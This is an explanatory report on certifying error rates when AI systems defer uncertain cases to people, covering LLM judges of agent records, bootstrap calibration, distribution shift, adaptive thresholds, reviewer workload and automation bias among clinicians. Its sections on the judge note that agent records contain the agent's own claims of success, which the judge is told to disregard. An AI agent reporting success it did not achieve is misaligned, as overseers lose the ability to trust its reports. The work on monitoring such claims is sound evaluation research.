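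This also means that the 17.5 percent doesn't show that the original guarantee failed, because a true error rate of 14 percent would be within the error budget. In simulations where Gan and colleagues knew the true rate, the standard certificate almost never failed, even in three designs meant to break it. They acknowledge this and present the resampling result as a measure of what a team would see on similar corpora. The result still matters to an insurer that evaluates agents in batches of 32 tasks, because a batch can go well over the error budget.

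### The task-level bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand. Gan and colleagues draw whole tasks instead of single records:

1. Choose 40 candidate thresholds that reject between 2 and 98 percent of the calibration records.
2. For each threshold, count the rejected records and the errors among them, task by task.
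3. Draw as many tasks as the calibration set contains, with repeats allowed. Each task brings all its records with it.
4. Divide the total errors in the draw by the total rejected records.
5. Repeat the draw many times (800 in the simulations) and sort the resulting error rates.
6. Accept the threshold if the 99.875th percentile of these rates is within the budget. This percentile comes from dividing the 5 percent failure allowance by 40.
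7. Keep the accepted threshold that rejects the most records. If none passes, certify nothing.

Suppose a threshold rejects 10 records from each of 20 tasks and makes 10 errors, an error rate of 5 percent. If the errors come from 10 different tasks, no draw can have an error rate above 10 percent, because each task contributes at most one error. If all 10 come from a single task, the error rate is at least 15 percent in any draw that includes that task three or more times, which happens in about 7.5 percent of draws. The standard certificate is the same in both cases because it depends only on the totals.

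The bootstrap is an approximation that improves with more tasks. Gan and colleagues have no proof that it works for any given finite number of tasks, so they tested it on simulated data with 20 to 500 tasks and correlations of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. In each setting, they ran 300 trials and measured the true error rate of the chosen threshold on 150,000 new records. The error rate exceeded the budget in at most 1 percent of trials. With 50 or more tasks, coverage was within about one percentage point of the standard certificate's.

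Methods with finite-sample guarantees for clustered data did much worse. One applies the exact bound to a single record from each task, and another applies Hoeffding's bound to each task's average error. Neither certified anything on the seven real corpora. With 40 candidate thresholds and a 10 percent budget, the exact bound needs 64 accepted tasks without an error. The live-website corpus has only 68 tasks, so the judge would have to accept nearly all of them without an error.

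Part of this problem comes from trying so many thresholds. If the insurer chose one threshold on a pilot sample and certified it on new tasks, 29 error-free tasks would be enough. A judge that rejects about 58 percent of records might reach that number with 68 tasks, though a single error would raise the requirement from 29 to 46.

The bootstrap can only resample errors that occurred, so a threshold with no errors in the calibration data passes however few records it covers. The simulations didn't reveal this weakness. On the smallest corpus, the bootstrap certified 13 of 21 records, evidently because none of the 13 was an error. Even if those records were independent, the exact 95 percent upper limit on their error rate would be about 21 percent. Gan and colleagues disregard this result because the corpus has only seven tasks.

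Adding more tasks doesn't remove the weakness if the judge is poor. Suppose a judge scores 500 independent records at random, and 15 percent of them are successes. If the strictest threshold rejects 10 records, there is about a 20 percent chance that none of those 10 is a success. The bootstrap would then certify a threshold with a true error rate of 15 percent, although the budget is 10 percent. Gan and colleagues report that they couldn't construct any setting in which their method fails, but their simulated judges all separated successes from failures well.

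The insurer could prevent this by also requiring the threshold to pass the exact bound. On the live-website corpus, that would reduce the certified share from 58.5 percent to at most 43 percent. A method that accounts for clustering is normally stricter than one that ignores it, so the bootstrap's higher figure is a reason for caution.

### How much work the judge could take over

The judge is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Gan and colleagues prompted it to disregard the agent's claims of success and answer with one word, SUCCESS or FAIL. The score is the probability of SUCCESS divided by the combined probability of both words. They fine-tuned the model on labelled records from other tasks in the same corpus, then used reinforcement learning with penalties for wrong verdicts. On some corpora, they chose a heavier penalty for rejecting a success.

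The table shows the share of records that the judge could reject under a 10 percent budget. The first column gives the limit for a perfect judge. This limit is one minus the minimum deferral rate, calculated with the agents' success rate as the base error rate. The table omits the two corpora with fewer than 20 tasks.

| Corpus | Perfect judge | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
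| Tool use | 57.8% | 0% | 29.7% |
| Live websites | 82.2% | 51.0% | 58.5% |
| Miniature web tasks, weak agents | 93.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Miniature web tasks, strong agents | 82.2% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Code repair | 61.1% | 0% | 0% |

Gan and colleagues audited the thresholds on tasks they had not used for training or calibration. With a 10 percent budget, they reported error rates of 1.1 to 1.2 percent for tool use, 2.7 to 3.7 percent for live websites, and at most 2.2 percent for the miniature web tasks.

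These audits are stronger evidence than the resampling test. The bootstrap chooses its thresholds by the same calculation as that test, so it is almost certain to pass on its own calibration data. However, the audits support the thresholds more clearly than they support the certified shares. Gan and colleagues say the shares come from calibrating on separate tasks, but they report mostly the same shares for the procedure run directly on the test scores. Calibrating on the separate tasks alone certified 15 percent of tool-use records, about half of the 29.7 percent in the table, and 53.7 percent of live-website records. An insurer that has to fix its threshold in advance should expect shares closer to these lower figures.

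Larger models were not consistently better than the small judge. On the live-website records, GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning step by step, certified 70.4 percent at roughly 100 times the cost per decision, and Claude Sonnet 5 certified 49.7 percent. Neither certified any tool-use records. The tool-use comparison is uneven, because the small judge had been trained on records from that corpus and Claude gave a usable score for only 741 of the 1,280 records.

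If each record takes six minutes to read, rejecting 58.5 percent of live-website records would save about 58 hours per thousand records. People would still have to check every apparent success, because the system could release nothing automatically under a 10 percent budget on any corpus.

Even a judge within its error budget can distort an agent's measured success rate. In 1,000 live-website records, about 260 are successes. If the judge rejects 585 records and 10 percent of those are successes, it discards 58 successes, and the agent's measured success rate drops from 26 percent to about 20. At the audited error rate of 2.7 percent, it would discard about 16. The insurer should also check these errors separately for each agent, because a judge that rejects one agent's successes more often will make that agent look worse relative to its competitors.

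### Code repair: when the evidence is missing

In the larger code-repair corpus, an agent tries to fix a fault in a program, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. The judge can read a record that contains the agent's changes and its claim to have fixed the fault, but not the tests or their results.

The untrained judge ranked a random success above a random failure 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Fine-tuning raised this to 64.5 percent, and after reinforcement learning it was 53 percent again. None of these judges received a certificate for any share of the records. A judge tested on a second code corpus of 6,306 tasks ranked records about as poorly.

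Certifying nothing is the right result here. The corpus has the largest effective sample size of the seven, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. The procedure also certified large shares of the web records, which serve as controls, so it doesn't refuse everything. For terminal sessions, 13 tasks are too few to support either a certificate or a firm refusal.

The insurer could face the same problem if its agent's record ends with "cancellation submitted" and only a separate database shows whether the cancellation went through. A judge that reads only the record can't determine the outcome, even if it reports high confidence. Before calibrating a judge, the insurer should ask a few experienced staff whether they could determine the outcome from the same records.

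A small pilot can also give a rough forecast. Gan and colleagues found that the best certified share on each corpus was close to

$$1.08\,(1-\pi)(2A-1) - 0.05,$$

where $\pi$ is the agents' success rate and $A$ is the untrained judge's AUROC for ranking successes above failures. For live websites, this gives 58 percent. For code repair it gives a value slightly below zero. The formula comes from only seven corpora, two of them with too few tasks for a reliable certificate, so it is better for spotting hopeless cases than for planning staff numbers.

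### Testing the judge on a new source

The study is a recent preprint. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points between judges could be due to chance. The audits cover new tasks, but only from the same corpora.

Gan and colleagues tested judges on kinds of work missing from the judges' training data. A judge trained without web records certified 56 percent of the live-website records, while one trained without tool-use records certified only 4.5 percent of the tool-use records. In both cases, they chose the threshold using labelled records from the new corpus. The experiments therefore test whether a judge's ranking carries over, but not whether a threshold fixed on one source would stay within budget on another.

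The live-website corpus would allow such a test. Its 1,289 labelled records come from five benchmarks and four agents, and the judge trained without web records has seen none of them. A tester could withhold each benchmark and each agent from calibration in turn. Whenever a vendor releases a new version of the insurer's agent, the insurer should check the old threshold on a labelled sample of that version's records before letting the judge reject any of them.

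## What to change when the system fails the test

When the insurer's software misroutes too many of the handwritten forms it accepts, the insurer should find the cause before changing anything. Raising the confidence threshold works only if the errors have lower scores than most of the correct decisions. Other failures require a different confidence score, a better predictor or more labelled data.

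### Finding the cause

If the result is undecided, as with System C's 50 errors among 550 accepted forms, the tester should run a larger test before changing the system. If the system clearly fails and rechecking confirms the labels, the tester can compare the system's deferral rate with the minimum deferral rate. A system below the minimum must defer more or use a predictor that makes fewer mistakes, such as a larger model.

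If the system deferred enough forms but kept the wrong ones, the tester should sort the accepted errors by score. Suppose two vendors each accept 600 of 1,000 forms at a threshold of 0.8 and misroute 120 of them:

| Confidence score | Forms accepted | Errors, vendor X | Errors, vendor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.85 | 200 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 150 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 130 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.95–1.00 | 120 | 5 | 24 |

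With a threshold of 0.9, vendor X would have accepted 250 forms and misrouted 15, or 6 percent. Vendor Y would have misrouted 50, still 20 percent, so it needs a better confidence score.

Replacing the score can help much more than combining several scores. Kotte compared six scores, including self-consistency, which is the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer. On trivia questions, self-consistency ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a score based on the gap between the two most likely next words. Self-consistency was best on seven of eight datasets, though it requires ten extra runs per case. A weighted combination of scores improved the ranking by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and it never received a certificate where all the individual scores had failed.

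If only one broker's forms fail, the insurer needs labelled documents from that broker. Applying the strictest group's threshold to all mail can eliminate nearly all automation, as it did in Zhou and Wang's simulation. A separate threshold for that broker preserves more automation, provided that the software can recognise the broker before applying a threshold.

If a system defers on easy controls, this suggests that its threshold is too cautious, often because the calibration set is too small for the bound in use. Kotte certified 8.0 percent of settings using a betting bound and a quarter of each dataset for calibration, compared with 7.5 percent using Hoeffding's bound and 70 percent of the data. Changing the bound can therefore greatly reduce the amount of labelling needed.

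The threshold search can also be at fault. Kotte's procedure starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration cases and stops at the first failure. But with a 10 percent budget, his version of Hoeffding's bound needs 150 accepted cases to pass, even if none is wrong. Unless many cases share the highest scores, the search fails at its first step, however good the looser thresholds are. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, report a similar failure in a system for language models that choose from a list of options. In one of six runs with a 5 percent budget, the strictest threshold failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed. The search should start at a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass with a few errors.

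### Recalibrating on the new inputs

When a system fails on a new source, the most direct fix is to label a random sample of that source's documents and repeat the threshold search on them. This restores the guarantee if later documents from the source resemble the sample. It can't lower the deferral rate below the minimum or make an uninformative score informative.

How many forms staff must label depends on how many accepted cases the exact bound requires. With 10 errors, a threshold needs 167 accepted forms to pass a 10 percent error budget. If it accepts half of all forms, staff must label about 335. Searching over several thresholds requires more labeled forms, unless the insurer first picks one on a pilot sample.

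Retraining the predictor on the new documents is riskier because it can worsen performance on the old ones. Saeed and colleagues keep a retrained model only if it beats the current one on held-out new cases and loses no more than 5 points of accuracy on cases from earlier sources. Their method was more accurate than all five comparison methods with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than them with a 4-billion-parameter model.

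With newly certified thresholds, the larger model accepted 86 percent of cases on the original tasks, with an error rate of 4.7 percent. The smaller one accepted 64.5 percent, with an error rate of 11.6 percent, above the 10 percent limit. Each figure comes from a single run, and the guarantee allows the error rate to exceed the limit occasionally, but an insurer shouldn't assume that a recalibrated system has recovered.

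### Weighting the old calibration data

If the insurer has plenty of new mail but no labels for it yet, it can give more weight to the old calibration documents that resemble the new ones. For example, if 50 percent of the calibration documents and 90 percent of the new mail are handwritten, each handwritten calibration document gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each typed one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The insurer then computes the accepted error rate as a weighted average.

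Weighting also reduces the effective sample size of the calibration set, for which a common estimate is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 500 documents of each kind, the 1,000 weighted calibration documents count as about 610 equally weighted ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 were handwritten, they would count as about 25, too few to certify a 10 percent budget at 95 percent confidence even if the system made no errors. If none were handwritten, there would be no handwritten documents to give more weight to.

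When the groups aren't known, software can estimate the weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, first convert each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones, and turn its estimated probability $p$ that a question is new into a weight:

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

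The method also reserves some weight for an imaginary calibration case with the worst possible score. If a few old questions carry most of the weight, this reserved weight grows, and the method returns larger sets of answers. In the extreme case, it returns every possible answer, and the mail room system would defer every document.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on 272 pairs of subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. They wanted 90 percent of the answer sets to contain the right answer. For several models, unweighted calibration missed that target on more than half the pairs. Weighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for every model, and it helped most where the shortfall was largest. It made the sets only modestly larger.

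The method assumes that similar questions have similarly distributed scores. If a new broker uses the word "cancellation" for a change of address, a letter that looks like earlier ones can need a different answer, and weighting by the text can't correct for that. The theory allows for such differences, but their size can't be measured without new labels. The results also apply to answer sets and don't establish a limit on accepted errors. In the simulations by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, which did concern accepted errors, nearly all the certificates were lost when the change in the mix had to be estimated.

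### Detecting a change and stopping automation

An insurer can watch for changes without labelling anything by tracking the share of documents its software decides rather than defers. Suppose the software normally decides 65 percent of 1,000 documents a day. If the documents are independent, chance typically moves that share by about 1.5 points, so a day below 60.5 or above 69.5 percent is unusual. Staff could then take over all the documents while they label a random sample and find out what changed. They should respond the same way to a rise as to a fall, because the new documents may be easy or the software may be overconfident.

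This alarm misses confident mistakes. In Zhou and Wang's simulation, violations became far more common on withheld groups, but coverage fell by only about two points, too little to trigger the alarm.

Saeed and colleagues also compare how often a model predicts each category in a window of 50 cases with that category's usual frequency. They report that this test detected 95 to 99 percent of the changes in category mix that tests based on confidence or text missed. They set the alarms so that at most 5 percent of unchanged streams would trigger one.

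A change in the mix isn't necessarily harmful, though. Before fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy on the altered mixes was below their average on ordinary data in only one of four comparisons. When the alarm goes off, staff should therefore check a labelled sample and use the result to decide whether to resume automation.

### What SHIFT-JEV certifies

SHIFT-JEV combines several of these remedies. The system assigns each input to the most similar *regime*, a known source or type of task with its own calibration data, and applies the threshold certified for that regime. Inputs unlike any known regime get the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two datasets that stand in for future shifts. All inputs get this stricter threshold after an alarm.

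The guarantee covers only known regimes. If a regime's later cases are exchangeable with its calibration cases, the accepted error rate stays within budget with at least 90 percent probability. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and report how often the system exceeded its budget under those shifts. They tested each model on nine shifted test sets with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model. The table gives average coverage and the number of tests that exceeded a 10 percent budget.

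| Rule | 0.6-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, one threshold | 43%, 15 over | 56%, 5 over |
| Learned score, one threshold | 38%, 5 over | 56%, 3 over |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33%, 4 over | 60%, 6 over |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every input | 33%, 3 over | 53%, 2 over |

The learned score combines the number of options with several signs of uncertainty, such as the margin between the two most likely options. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from that score, and assigning inputs to regimes made little difference. The training runs share test items, so small differences between these counts mean little.

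With a 5 percent budget, the full system had no violations, but Saeed and colleagues call this record vacuous because the system accepted none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4 percent with the larger one.

In another test, the correct option was removed from some questions, leaving only wrong answers. SHIFT-JEV still answered about 60 percent of them with a 10 percent budget. The text of each question was unchanged, so the system's measure of unfamiliarity couldn't detect the problem. An insurer that adopts SHIFT-JEV would still need its stress set to include inputs with no correct answer, such as stray wedding invitations.

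### Updating the threshold from feedback

Software can also adjust its threshold continually as it receives feedback on its decisions. *Adaptive conformal inference*, for example, moves the threshold a small step after each case. Kotte compared it with thresholds fixed before deployment, first under gradual changes. One test calibrated the thresholds on the first 60 percent of each dataset and used the rest in its original order. Fixed thresholds exceeded the budget in 15 of 25 settings, and adaptive ones in 1. In another test, with more and more difficult examples, the violation rate rose from 8 to 56 percent with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12 percent with adaptive ones.

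The usual explanation is that a threshold adjusted in small steps can keep up with a small change, particularly if it was nearly right to begin with. But the violation counts don't show how many cases the adaptive system still decided. Kotte also says these figures come from an original run, in which fixed thresholds exceeded their budgets in several settings even on random splits. Some of the 60 percent may therefore be unrelated to gradual change.

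The harder experiment moved systems to a different dataset, with a 10 percent budget:

| Change after calibration | Models | Base error rate on new data | Fixed threshold over budget | Adaptive threshold over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news articles to names in social media | 6 | 40–53% | 5 | 5 |
| Names in news articles to names in Wikipedia | 6 | 43–63% | 5 | 5 |
| Trivia to questions typed into Google | 4 | 75–84% | 4 | 4 |

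The adaptive total was 14 of 16 for each of seven step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. The few runs within budget deferred everything or nearly everything.

These results may say little about adaptation in general, because the published rule appears to move the threshold in the wrong direction. Kotte gives it as

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $e_t$ is 1 if the system accepted case $t$ and got it wrong, and 0 if it was right or deferred. With a 10 percent budget and a step size of 0.01, an accepted error lowers the threshold by 0.009, so the system accepts more. A deferral raises it by 0.001, so the system defers more.

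A system with a high error rate would then tend to end up accepting or deferring nearly everything. The published results fit this pattern, with eight of the 16 runs deferring at most 10 percent of cases and five deferring at least 75 percent. In nine runs, the adaptive threshold led to a higher accepted error rate than the fixed one. The same fault could explain the good results under gradual change, since a system that accepts few cases at the start would drift towards deferring everything.

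Reversing the sign wouldn't be enough, because the rule counts a deferral as a case without an error. It would therefore steer the error rate across all incoming cases, including deferred ones, towards 10 percent. If the system answered only half the cases, about 20 percent of its answers would be wrong.

### Why feedback on accepted cases isn't enough

To control the error rate among accepted cases, the software could raise the threshold by 0.009 after each accepted error, lower it by 0.001 after each correct decision, and leave it unchanged after a deferral. If the threshold starts at 0.8 and the software gets every form from a new broker wrong, 23 errors in a row push the threshold above 1. The software then accepts nothing and gets no more feedback, so it would keep deferring even after ordinary mail returned. It can detect an improvement only by accepting cases, some of which it may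 get wrong.

Kotte's full-feedback monitor avoids this problem because it receives the correct answer for deferred cases too, so it can gather evidence about a threshold before accepting anything. On the 16 transfers, it deferred every case and never exceeded the budget. A version that received feedback only on accepted cases exceeded the budget on 14 transfers.

The monitor's acceptance rates of 65 to 97 percent came from easier streams. In one, a 14-billion-parameter model filled in JSON records. With a 10 percent budget, the monitor accepted 388 of 600 and made no errors. For a single threshold, its bound first drops to 10 percent after 212 error-free cases, the same number it deferred, so it apparently accepted everything once it had enough evidence. With a 40 percent budget, it accepted 96 to 97 percent of news articles for two models and 56 percent of cases in one of the transfers from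 news to social media.

Kotte also offers a proof that feedback on accepted cases can't suffice, but the argument applies equally to a system with full feedback. The proof requires the error rate on accepted cases to stay within the budget at every moment. Whatever feedback the system gets, an adversary can make the first accepted case wrong, which puts the rate at 100 percent, so only a system that accepts nothing can meet the requirement.

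The monitor's guarantee is weaker because it covers the average error rate over all past cases that score above a threshold, including those it deferred. A long good record can therefore hide a sudden change. After 1,000 error-free cases, the monitor could make about 60 errors in a row under the same bound before it stopped accepting cases. Full feedback has a practical advantage, but it doesn't protect every new source.

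*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, by Lee, Jung and Park (2025), describes a system that learns when to abstain using feedback only on the questions it answers. The system picks a threshold at random for each question, favouring those that have worked well, so it keeps trying different ones. It also learns about many thresholds from the feedback on each answer. For example, if an answer with a score of 0.7 is wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let that error through.

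The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, but only over the whole stream. Excess errors, as a share of all $T$ questions, shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. This doesn't conflict with Kotte's argument about every moment, because the guarantee allows early errors. The guarantee is also loose. With 60,000 questions, 1,000 possible thresholds, a 10 percent error budget and 50 percent coverage, the formula permits an error rate of about 20 percent among accepted answers, at 90 percent confidence.

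In experiments of that length, Lee and colleagues mixed an easier and a harder set of questions. With GPT-5.4 and a constant mix, the error rate among answers was 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set and 13.8 percent when four fifths did. Across the experiments, the error rate on the harder questions stayed between about 16 and 21 percent, so the overall rate met the budget only when there were enough easy questions. A small language model supplied the feedback. It disagreed with people on 8 percent of a sample of answers, which is a lot relative to a 10 percent error budget.

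The insurer's feedback is almost the reverse of what these methods assume. Staff produce an answer for every deferred document but check an accepted one only if a department sends it back. Checking every accepted document would provide full feedback but cancel the savings. Checking a random sample would take less work and also catch errors that no department reports, although the monitor's bound would have to account for the sampling.

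### Retesting after a change

Vendor X's new threshold of 0.9 looks good because the insurer chose it after seeing which forms were wrong. The insurer should therefore check the 6 percent error rate on new forms that weren't used to choose the threshold, retrain the predictor or select the score. It can rerun the old stress set to check that the repair did what the vendor intended, but a good result on that set doesn't count as a pass.

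Saeed and colleagues follow this rule with the last row of the SHIFT-JEV table. They discovered after the experiment that applying the stricter threshold to every input had an advantage, so they present the advantage as a finding to confirm and don't include the change in their method.

Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, even with fresh forms. If a vendor submits ten versions, each slightly over budget and each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The insurer can divide the 5 percent among the attempts, allowing 2.5 percent for the first retest, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on. With a 10 percent budget, a system that makes no errors then needs 36 accepted forms to pass the first retest and 42 to pass the second, instead of 29.

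The error budget must stay the same after the errors are known, because raising it can turn a failure into a pass without changing any of the system's decisions. In Kotte's experiments, no name-finding setting earned a certificate with a 10 percent budget, but 16 percent did with a 30 percent budget and 28 percent with a 40 percent budget. If the insurer finds that it misjudged the cost of a mistake, it can set a new budget for future tests, with the reason in writing, but the old result remains a failure.

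Each repair needs a different retest:

| Symptom | What to change | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The result is undecided | Nothing in the system | A larger set of new forms at the same threshold |
| The deferral rate is below the minimum | Raise the threshold or improve the predictor | A fresh stress set and new controls |
| Accepted errors cluster just above the threshold | Raise the threshold | A fresh stress set and new controls |
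| Accepted errors occur equally often at all scores | Replace the confidence score and recalibrate | A fresh stress set, with results by score |
| One source exceeds the budget | Send its documents to staff, label a sample and set a separate threshold | New documents from that source and from the others |
| The system defers many easy controls | Add calibration data, use a tighter bound or start the search at a looser threshold | New controls and a fresh stress set, since accepted errors may rise |
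| Familiar documents arrive in new proportions | Weight the calibration data | A labelled sample of the new mix |
| Coverage or category counts change suddenly | Stop automation and label a random sample | New mail at the threshold proposed for the restart |
| The mail changes slowly | Update the threshold using random checks of accepted documents | A later period in date order, with coverage and errors for each week |

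## What happens to the cases the system hands over

System C accepted 550 of the insurer's 1,000 handwritten forms, misrouted 50 of them and passed the other 450 to staff. A misrouted form causes the customer the same trouble whether software or a person made the mistake, so a stress test should follow the deferred forms until someone has routed them.

### Counting the reviewers' errors

Suppose staff misroute 15 percent of the deferred forms. That adds about 68 errors to the software's 50, so 11.8 percent of all the forms go to the wrong department, even though the software's own error rate of 9.1 percent is within the 10 percent budget. With $d$ for the deferral rate, $R$ for the accepted error rate and $H$ for the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, the whole-system error rate is

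$$W = (1-d)\,R + d\,H.$$

To keep $W$ within 10 percent, staff could misroute at most 50 of the 450 forms, or 11.1 percent. The tester has to measure $H$ on deferred forms, because staff probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary mail.

Reviewer errors can also make full deferral more expensive than system C. When a review costs 1 unit and a misrouted form costs 20, full deferral is cheaper if staff never make mistakes. If they err on 15 percent of all handwritten forms, full deferral costs 1,000 units for reviews and 3,000 for errors, while system C costs 450 for reviews and about 2,350 for errors. Staff would probably do better on the 550 forms that the software accepted, but full deferral would be cheaper only if they misrouted fewer than about 4 percent of those.

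Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the rule for a single case. Let $q$ be the probability that the software is right, $r$ the probability of an error after review, $c$ the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of an error. Accepting the software's answer costs $(1-q)L$ on average and reviewing it costs $c + rL$, so review is cheaper only if

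$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c/L = 1/20$, the cutoff is 95 percent if reviewers make no mistakes and 80 percent if they are wrong 15 percent of the time. The rule minimises cost but doesn't limit errors, so an insurer that must keep errors below a set level may have to defer more cases than the rule requires.

### When deferrals exceed review capacity

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 documents a day and its staff can review 1,000. On ordinary mail, system C defers 6 percent, or 600 documents. If all the mail were as hard as the handwritten forms, it would defer 45 percent, or 4,500. Even if only a tenth of the mail were handwritten forms and the rest were ordinary, it would defer 990, nearly as many as the staff can review.

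Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that balancing a workload over a month is different from balancing it every day. In a month with 21 ordinary working days and one day of 4,500 deferrals, staff have 17,100 documents to review and capacity for 22,000, but 3,500 documents are still waiting at the end of the busiest day.

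The insurer could let the extra documents queue. This stays within the error budget, but five such consecutive days would leave a backlog of 17,500 documents. Once deferrals returned to 600 a day, staff could clear only 400 old documents daily and would need about 44 working days to catch up. If a cancellation request has a deadline, a correct decision may come too late.

A **safe default** is a fixed action for any case that staff don't reach in time, such as leaving an insurance policy in force. The customer stays insured but may pay for cover she no longer wants. A claim for water damage has no harmless default. The tester should count each default as a decision and measure how often it is wrong. Lonkar recommends that time-outs, failed checks and unsupported document types lead to review or quarantine, never to automatic processing.

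The insurer might **lower the intake** by asking the new broker to send typed forms or to spread its mail over several weeks. This is much harder when customers are all reporting damage from the same storm.

Lowering the confidence threshold would clear the queue fastest, but it would defeat the purpose of deferring. If system C deferred only 1,000 of the 10,000 forms, at least a third of its own decisions would be wrong, so it would misroute at least 3,000 forms a day instead of 500. The deferral rate would also fall to 10 percent, so anyone watching only that figure might think the mail was nearly back to normal.

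Alves and colleagues also warn that a predictor trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the cases it will keep, at the expense of the rest. If staff are absent and the software has to decide their cases, it will be deciding the inputs it handles worst.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, treat the threshold as something that should change with the backlog. Their system answers questions with a language model or sends them to experts, and it pays for every wrong answer, every review and every round that a question waits. It defers if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the full cost of one more review, including the delay to later questions. In one version, the experts finish one question per round with probability $\mu$ and otherwise none. Clearing a queue of $b$ questions then costs on average

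$$\frac{h\,b(b+1)}{2\mu},$$

where $h$ is the cost of one question waiting for one round. Each addition to the queue costs more than the last, so the system will tend to accept less certain answers as the queue grows. Once the queue is full, it can't defer at all.

That is reasonable if the operator can put a price on both delay and error, but the model sets no limit on the error rate and assumes that experts are always right. An insurer with a fixed limit on errors could instead keep the threshold constant and use the queue length to decide when to slow intake or call in more staff.

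### Finding a threshold that meets both limits

Lonkar makes review capacity a condition for automation. The framework covers software that reads financial documents such as invoices and bank statements. The developer chooses the threshold $t$ that minimises the expected loss from accepted cases, plus the loss that remains after review, plus a weighted cost of reviewing, subject to two conditions:

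$$U_g(t) \le \eta_g \ \text{ for every critical type of error } g, \qquad P(s(X) < t) \le B.$$

$U_g$ is an upper confidence bound on the rate of one type of error, such as a wrong amount, a missing minus sign or a wrong account number, and $\eta_g$ is the highest rate the user will tolerate. $B$ is the largest share of documents that staff can review.

If no threshold meets every condition on the calibration data, the system doesn't qualify for autonomous use under that policy, and the developer may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. People could still use the system as an assistant and check its output.

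The minimum deferral rate allows a quick check before any search. No threshold can meet both an error budget $\alpha$ and a review limit $B$ if the base error rate is above

$$\alpha + B(1-\alpha).$$

For the insurer, with 10 percent for each, the highest base error rate at which a system could qualify is 19 percent. Handwritten forms have a base error rate of 40 percent, so a system that received only those could not qualify, however good its confidence score. If typed documents have a base error rate of 5 percent, a system with a perfect confidence score could qualify on mail that is up to 40 percent handwritten. System C reaches the limit of what its staff can handle when about 10 percent of the mail is handwritten.

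Lonkar also allows the limit to be set in hours, which matters because harder documents take longer to review. In 50 hours, staff can check 1,000 typed letters at three minutes each, but only 500 handwritten forms at six minutes each.

The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no experiments with it. Reviewers' mistakes count towards the loss, but neither condition limits them, so a system could qualify even if its whole-system error rate was far over budget. The insurer can prevent this by adding a third condition, an upper limit on $W$.

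### How clinicians responded to withheld advice

Developers often estimate a whole system's error by combining the software's decisions on the cases it accepts with decisions that people made earlier on their own. This assumes that people who know the software has deferred will decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine.

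The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

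Each clinician saw nine of the 45 cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw some of these predictions, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the others. They first had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. In both groups, three of the six cases contained at least one prediction that the software would withhold under selective prediction.

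Jabbour and colleagues chose the withheld predictions from the known diagnoses, not from a confidence score. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, about 11 percent of which were correct, to imitate an imperfect deferral rule. This separates the clinicians' reactions from the quality of the rule, but it also means that real software would usually defer less accurately. (The main text says that the rule withheld every wrong prediction. According to the appendix, however, the 107 predictions on display had an average accuracy of 91 percent, so some wrong ones must have remained.)

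The main results cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was one of those 28:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated, among conditions the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated, among conditions the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding it recovered 5 of them. The remaining 7-point shortfall was not statistically significant. With the advice withheld, unnecessary treatment returned almost to its original level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong advice. The rate of missed treatments rose from 31 to 42 percent, which was a statistically significant increase.

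Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the earlier check. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the conditions without a prediction. The insurer would face the same risk if its software filled in some fields of a form and left others for staff.

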